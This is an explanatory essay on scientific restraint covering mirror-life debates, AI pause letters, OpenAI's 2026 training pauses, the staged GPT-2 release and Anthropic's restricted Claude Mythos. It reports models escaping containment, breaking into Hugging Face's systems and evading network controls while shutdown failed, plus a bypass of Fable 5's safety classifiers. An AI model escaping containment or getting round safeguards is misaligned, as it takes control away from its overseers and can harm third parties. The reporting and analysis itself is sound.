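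Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the US biosecurity board, judge the research by three tests: whether it is needed to protect humanity from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether the risks can be minimised. They conclude that work on most mirror molecules passes these tests but work on mirror organisms does not. They also warn that the argument over "gain of function" became heated partly because people used the phrase for both routine and dangerous experiments, and that "mirror biology" could cause the same confusion.

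### Whether researchers everywhere agree

Japanese cell-synthesis researchers who met in September 2025 were much more favourable to mirror life than the international statements. Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, report that most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells if researchers could control them, for example because the cells were fragile. They also agreed on strict containment. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who had long considered mirror life a goal of his field, thought research towards it should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist, feared that a hasty ban would delay valuable products.

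Fujiwara and colleagues admit that the answers may reflect who attended. The organisers also began by asking whether regulation was necessary, whereas the 2024 group began by assessing the danger. Participants worried that rules would be hard to remove once made. That fear has some basis, but the NIH relaxed its gene-splicing rules within three years of issuing them.

Koichi Mikami, a social scientist at the meeting, thought it irresponsible for scientists to call for regulation without working out how to achieve it, and wrong for them to hold the discussion without the public. Countries have an economic reason to keep their rules loose, and Mikami noted that they had never agreed on common rules for genome editing.

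Zhu and Liu both work in China but disagree about early restrictions, and Perrin and Ellington, who doubt the danger, work in North America. The dispute is therefore not between Western and Asian scientists.

### Why restraint was easier than with bird flu

Restraint is easier with mirror life than it was for Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had finished papers with details that public health officials wanted. No one has made a mirror organism, and Ireland reports that no research group is known to be trying. The scientists who gave up the idea could still work on synthetic cells or mirror molecules. Michael Kay, an expert on mirror-image drugs at the University of Utah, signed the warning and could still pursue such drugs. Making a mirror organism would also be a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project, requiring so many people and so much money that a single optimistic laboratory could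 hardly complete it alone, which weakens the unilateralist's curse.

The Japanese participants named human cloning as a rare case in which an international ban had held, and thought this was partly because cloning people offered limited benefits. Mirror organisms also offer limited benefits for now, but mirror ribosomes offer more. Most researchers at the meeting resisted red lines when they imagined that these would prohibit their own work. Restraint will probably become harder as useful components come closer to working. The chief scientist of a synthetic biotechnology company told the meeting that a mirror system for making proteins would probably be sold as long as there was demand, though perhaps only to authorised customers.

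## AI researchers' calls to pause or forbid AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 more than 1,100 people asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, and its rivals were trying to overtake it. The signatories wanted companies to interrupt work on products they were already selling, unlike the scientists who later urged colleagues not to create mirror life, which nobody had yet made.

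### The letters of 2023

The appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quoted OpenAI's view that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of their computing power. It added, "That point is now." It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

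Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented the Franck Report and Szilard's petition of 1945 as relevant to the letter. The comparison is only partly right, because Franck and Szilard had worked on the bomb they wanted to restrain, while few of the 2023 signatories were training anything like GPT-4. Bengio and Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to sign, worked in universities. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the exception among company leaders in supporting the letter. He founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month. A newcomer would have lost nothing from a halt at GPT-4's level and would have gained time to catch up.

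Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

Altman's criticism of the letter's detail had some merit. The letter covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes them as "larger". A smaller model can be more powerful if its developers train it better, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. Outsiders could hardly have checked compliance under either wording. The organisers made clear that they wanted a very small group of developers to pause, not all AI research. None of the leading laboratories announced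 a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The statement asked for no restrictions, so the company heads could sign it without changing anything at their companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. He thought it was too early to worry about superhuman AI, which did not yet exist.

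In November 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries acknowledged at a summit in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their statement may have helped make such warnings respectable, but the governments did not agree to limit AI development.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Like the mirror-life group, the signatories put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. They also wanted the public to have a say before anyone built the technology, which most AI researchers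 in the 2024 survey had not wanted. They did not say who would decide when either condition had been met.

SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 early signatories, including Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The total later reached almost 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute. Few of the signatories could have stopped the development of superintelligence themselves. SiliconANGLE (2025) found two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on the original list, but neither company's head signed.

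OpenAI's leaders have since given a reason for rejecting a ban. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of its benefits for science, business and security. But they accepted part of the signatories' concern, since they also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

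### Calls from inside the companies

In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the developers of the most capable models, wanted the leading companies to develop a coordinated way to pause, because rapid progress might cause people to lose control of AI. The company did not call for an immediate pause.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for government help in building tools to control the pace of development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

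Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include many people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

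The request became more urgent in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

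ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of international agreement that Amodei proposed. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles without ending deterrence. The analogy is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor.

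### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company attributed this to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Afterwards, staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

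Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had promised in its rules to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, because some training and testing already met its new security requirements. That may have been consistent with the promise, but OpenAI itself judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were adequate.

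The second pause followed a failure of the new precautions. On 20 September, a research model that was not supposed to have access to the live internet found a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run manually.

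OpenAI first stopped only that run. It then decided to halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI could resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then having testers attack the system again. The company also abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with further work on the model's behaviour.

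OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause ended on 1 October. It also says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These terms dealt with the failure that had caused the pause. They did not require rivals to stop, or society to be ready for more capable models, as the signatories of many of the open letters had wanted.

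### Who would have to stop

The calls and the pauses differed greatly in what they demanded of the people behind them:

| Call or pause | Who would have to stop | Did those people support it? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | The few companies able to go beyond GPT-4 | Hardly any of their leaders | The signatories wanted this but gave no method |
| Statement of May 2023 | Nobody | Leaders of the main companies signed | Nothing to check |
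| Statement of October 2025 | Anyone developing superintelligence | A few employees | The signatories gave no method |
| Letter of July 2026 | Nobody yet | More than 1,100 employees and two companies | The signatories wanted tools for this |
| OpenAI's pauses of 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Mostly through OpenAI's own reports |

Company leaders were most willing to sign when signing required no sacrifice. They may still have been sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might want everyone to slow down but could not risk slowing down alone.

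Suppose two laboratories each score 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each laboratory then scores more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would score more if both slowed down than if both raced. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this problem can arise even if every laboratory judges the danger correctly.

OpenAI nevertheless stopped twice without its rivals, probably because its runaway models had become a danger to the company itself. The Hugging Face break-in had led to a Senate investigation. If such trouble takes 2 points off the score for racing, a laboratory that races scores 2 when its rival slows down and −1 when its rival races. Slowing down would score 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so the laboratory should slow down whatever its rival does. A company may therefore stop alone to fix its own containment,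 but OpenAI's two stops are weak evidence that a company would stop alone for a risk that falls mainly on other people.

OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei called on the industry to do so.

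Competitors are unlikely to accept such costs for long unless they can see that others are bearing them too. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could notice if a supposedly paused run continued, but they would still need access to all of the company's computing and permission to report what they found. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for when it resumed training after its September pause. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carried the company's 23 October announcement that training had resumed. OpenAI later said the pause had ended about three weeks before that announcement.

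The 1974 moratorium on gene splicing held partly because public funders supported it. AI companies depend mainly on investors and customers, and no major funder made its money conditional on a pause. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, announced his support for the July letter, but in September President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

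Competition law is another obstacle that the biologists of 1974 did not face. Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one. Altman thought OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for an exemption. Within ten days someone had sued, claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason not to agree on the dates or limits that a joint pause would require.

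### Whether the letters serve incumbents or distract from present harms

Some critics suspect that large AI companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

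This objection applies to some proposals more than others. Certification for every new model would burden newcomers most, but a limit on only the most capable systems would mainly restrict the leading companies. The pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have held back OpenAI, then the market leader. *Pacing the Frontier* could lead to either kind of rule, because its signatories did not say how the tools should work.

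The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds the complaint that the companies could stop work themselves. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, answered that no company was willing to stop alone, so survival required coordination. Gao's answer justifies asking for government help with an industry-wide slowdown, but each company is still responsible for fixing its own unsafe systems, which OpenAI's pauses showed was possible.

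Other critics think the letters demand too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, called the July letter "softpedaling". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was weak but defended it, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether to slow down now. The letter was therefore better evidence of wide concern than of support for a pause.

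The objection about present harms came chiefly from researchers who study AI's effects on society. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose critique of language models the pause letter had cited, protested that the letter focused on imaginary future minds. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. The organisers replied that they were worried about present harms too. The letter partly supports this reply, since according to Fortune (2023) it also called for liability rules for harm caused by AI and for institutions to handle economic and political disruption.

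There is little sign that the letters made AI researchers forget such problems, since few respondents to the 2024 survey named extinction as their main worry. The letters may have had more effect on politicians and journalists, whose attention the survey did not measure.

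## Two language models with delayed or limited release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A company that has trained a model can still decide who may use it and when. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over most of 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

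### The four releases of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages, so it could continue almost any passage. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, it produced a nine-paragraph news article. According to Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the company worried about misleading news, impersonation and automated abuse. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model and published the smallest of four versions, but held back the larger ones, the training code and key parts of the data.

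Developers usually measure the size of a model by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released the versions in order of size:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released to everyone | Who could use the larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI and selected partners |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and selected partners |
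| November | 1.5 billion | No larger version existed |

These are OpenAI's corrected counts. It first gave the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.

Many AI researchers were disappointed. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". They also complained that few outsiders could try the largest version, because researchers in the field expect to test one another's results. Crootof, a law professor, accepts that a company might cite security to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposes that the company publish what the system can do and why it is holding back, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did much of this. It also shared the larger versions with outside researchers who were working on countermeasures, though it chose those researchers itself.

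Other developers followed OpenAI's example. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and researchers in Seattle withheld the largest version of Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, set out to replicate the largest GPT-2 and publish the result, but decided against publishing to support the new norm.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, and argued that others could do the same and that an open model would help researchers prepare defences. Leahy's restraint therefore delayed public access to such a model by a couple of months at most. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, although it is hard to say that the two graduates made a mistake, because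 no great harm seems to have followed.

### What OpenAI learned from waiting

OpenAI used the nine months to watch for misuse and to let outside researchers test the larger versions. Irene Solaiman and colleagues published the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). On public forums they found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no evidence that anyone had misused it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning.

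Some of the tests were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector correctly identified about 95% of the largest version's output. But if one article in a hundred were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, it would flag about five genuine articles for every machine-written one.

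Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news articles on a scale from one to ten. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest version, since the public already had one that was nearly as convincing. An advantage of staged release is that a developer can measure what each step adds. But the same reasoning could lead a developer to release something very dangerous through a series of steps that each seem unimportant.

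People may not have misused GPT-2 because they had little use for it, or because the delay gave them less opportunity. The first explanation is more likely, because no large campaign built on GPT-2 came to light after November either. GPT-2 was too weak for the kind of misuse OpenAI anticipated, but OpenAI was roughly right about what people would eventually do with such models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites an operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which someone used the company's models to run about 100 fake social media accounts to sway public opinion.

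Releasing GPT-2 in stages had few drawbacks for OpenAI and gave the field practice at handling such releases. It worked for gathering evidence, but it could delay access only until someone else published an equivalent model.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic judged that the model could outdo all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. This skill came from a general ability to write and reason about code, rather than from being built specially for hacking. Over a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

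Anthropic gave Mythos access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

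After the announcement, according to InfoQ (2026), Reddit users asked whether the talk about Mythos was hype or marketing, and mentioned GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI had withheld in 2019 on safety grounds. The software developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic, and titled his article *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

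Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building dangerously capable models, but it also offered evidence that outsiders could check. It described three flaws that maintainers had already repaired. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. For flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can confirm that its account has not changed. OpenAI had no equally good way to let people check its fears about GPT-2.

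More evidence came within weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, as Happe and colleagues note. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

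Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software can publish it at once, which warns users and forces the maker to act but also informs attackers. The alternative is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Security researchers have argued about the two since the 1990s, and software makers have generally preferred coordination. Anthropic follows roughly these steps, which it sets out in its May report on the project and in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026):

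1. Its staff or an outside security firm reproduce the flaw, to make sure that it is real, and assess how serious it is.
2. They check whether a fix already exists, then send a private report to the software's maintainers.
3. The maintainers write and test a repair, known as a patch.
4. They release the patch and users install it.
5. Anthropic publishes the details. The flaw usually also gets an entry in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number.

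By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, even if there is no patch. If the software maker releases a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the release so that users have time to install it. The deadline discourages makers from ignoring reports, but it can expose users if the maker is merely slow. Google and Microsoft quarreled over this in 2015, when Google held to its 90-day limit, according to Tech Brew.

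The practice resembles the delays that biologists have tried, but it has a clear end point because a patch removes most of the danger of publishing a software flaw. By contrast, nobody could have made people immune to the altered bird flu of 2011 within 90 days.

### More flaws than people can repair

The 90-day convention rests on the assumption that serious flaws are hard to find, so that reports arrive slowly enough for people to deal with them. Mythos undermined that assumption. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also used it to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and classified 6,202 of them as serious. People had carefully checked 1,752 of those by then and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious.

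Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people, and a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who repairs such flaws one at a time, at two weeks each, can repair six before the 90-day disclosure deadline. If 20 reports arrive on the same day, 14 flaws will still be open when the deadline passes. Anthropic must then either publish details of the unrepaired flaws or withhold them, even though someone else's AI may soon find the same flaws.

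Anthropic's public counts of flaws in open-source software show how far repair has lagged behind. The May figures come from a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from the dashboard itself, Anthropic (2026):

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects affected | Known to be patched | Share patched |
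|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The May figure was low partly because many of the reports were recent. But by November the first reports were far older than 90 days, and the share patched had only doubled.

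Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its published records. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that maintainers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That figure makes the project look worse than it was, because Anthropic had told maintainers about less than a tenth of the findings. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn.

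Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings checked were real, because the records contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But the 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings were about 9% of the 2,736 in the records, close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's claim implies. They outnumbered the fixed findings because so few had been fixed. More may be withdrawn as maintainers get through the reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed only one as a security flaw.

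Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the flaws that both the AI and the maintainers had rated, the AI called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use it. When flaws are found faster than they can be repaired, inflated ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs when its detailed record listed 202. He still considers AI very valuable for finding flaws.

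Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. In June, VulnCheck described one such case, in which the security firm AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and provided a fix well before Anthropic's report. If friendly researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers can too, and the 90 days of secrecy protect users less than they used to.

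A shorter deadline would reduce that risk but give maintainers even less time. One version of Anthropic's policy sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or publication after a patch, while also committing the company to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. Doing both will be hard. The better remedy is to speed up repairs. Anthropic's partners have begun to write patches with Mythos, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI had already published rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), because it expected AI to make such rules necessary.

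Project Glasswing at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Some partners had asked for this, but it meant that a bank without access to Mythos might not learn from what another bank had found. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed the usual disclosure standards.

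### One model in two versions

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, more than it could ever select individually. A general release would reach them, but it required safeguards against misuse that, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had.

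One week later Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards for general use. The organisations already in the project received the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

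Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they flag one, an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also flag harmless questions, but it said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and had not found one, although the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

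Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so it may have changed its position within a week only because it had finished testing them. But it had never said publicly how strong they had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had become more willing to release it. Crootof's advice to publish the reasons for withholding a model applies equally to releasing one.

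Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including those using Mythos 5 to defend important systems. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases.

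Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had been minor because weaker models that were already public could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. If it was right, the controls hindered defenders more than attackers. The episode also showed that a developer can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

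Anthropic has kept the two versions since. On 6 October it replaced its hand-picked list of partners with a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. The company released the current models on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they again share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Many flagged questions still go to older models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and by default the company keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

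This is managed access, which the US advisory board wanted for the details of the bird flu papers in 2011 but could not arrange in time. It was easier for Anthropic because a model on its servers can answer one person's question and refuse another's, while a scientific paper gives every reader the same details. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to build the system, since it can charge for both versions.

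### How the two cases compare

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse the company feared | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Cyberattacks |
| Evidence when it held back | Convincing samples of text | Thousands of unknown flaws, some of which maintainers had confirmed and repaired |
| Time until others had something similar | About six months | Under a month by one account; Anthropic expected many companies to need longer |
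| Time until general release | Nine months, with no restrictions | Two months, with safeguards |
| Who decided | OpenAI, until others published their own model | Anthropic, and for part of June the US government |

Neither company could point to harm that its model had already caused, but Anthropic's evidence was much stronger. The maintainers of an operating system can confirm that a flaw exists, whereas nobody could say in 2019 how much large numbers of machine-written articles would change what people believed. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026, soon after Anthropic's decision, researchers documented the first ransomware operation that an AI model had carried out entirely by itself. In such operations, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. This report makes it more credible that an unrestricted Mythos would have caused similar attacks, but does not prove it.

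It is less clear how much time the restriction gave defenders. Happe and colleagues say that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had capabilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview. On 2 June, however, Anthropic still expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to reach that level. Both may be right, since one rival can catch up long before most do. For defenders, the date when attackers can get such a model without safeguards matters more. Anthropic's restraint remains useful if a competitor restricts its own model, unlike the two Brown graduates, who let anyone download their version of GPT-2. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models that people can run on their own computers achieved competitive results in hacking tests, so defenders may have little time left.

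Competition also affects how widely a company offers a model once it is public. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power, but in July it made the model permanent in the more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this mainly to pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision concerned price and did not change the safeguards, but a company deciding how long to hold a model back faces the same pressure.

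In 2019 Crootof asked who should weigh the risks of releasing a model, suggesting the researchers, an independent board or a government. OpenAI decided for itself. Anthropic consulted the US government, which then overruled it. At the time, the industry and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a failure of safeguards was. By the day the controls ended, Anthropic had begun drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score each failure by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

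## AI models for biology and the data they are trained on, 2022 to 2026

Universities build most of the published AI models for biology, and they seldom keep control of them as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers had published the code for running 58% of them and restricted just 3.8% to an interface they controlled. Scientists who worry about misuse have therefore concentrated on the models' training data and on what happens to the designs they produce.

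### The drug company's warning

Software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, proposed 40,000 probably lethal molecules and rated many of the new ones as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. An invitation in 2020 from the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons prompted the experiment. The firm's staff worked mainly on computers and had associated such dangers with laboratories. They were disturbed by how little the experiment differed from their normal work. "It just felt a little surreal," Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the firm, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

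Urbina and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They stopped without checking whether anyone could make the molecules. In 2022 they and two experts on dual use published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that described the experiment in outline but left out the molecules and much of the method. Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the journal and its reviewers asked for further cuts, even though the data and software were widely available. Some people later e-mailed the company to ask for the molecules, which it says it will never share.

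This redaction was easier than it would have been for the bird flu papers, because the authors, reviewers and editors all wanted it. It keeps the list of molecules private for as long as the company does, but gives much less protection against someone repeating the experiment. The authors admitted that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They thought a warning justified the risk of sharing this information, because other companies were using similar software and might never have considered misuse.

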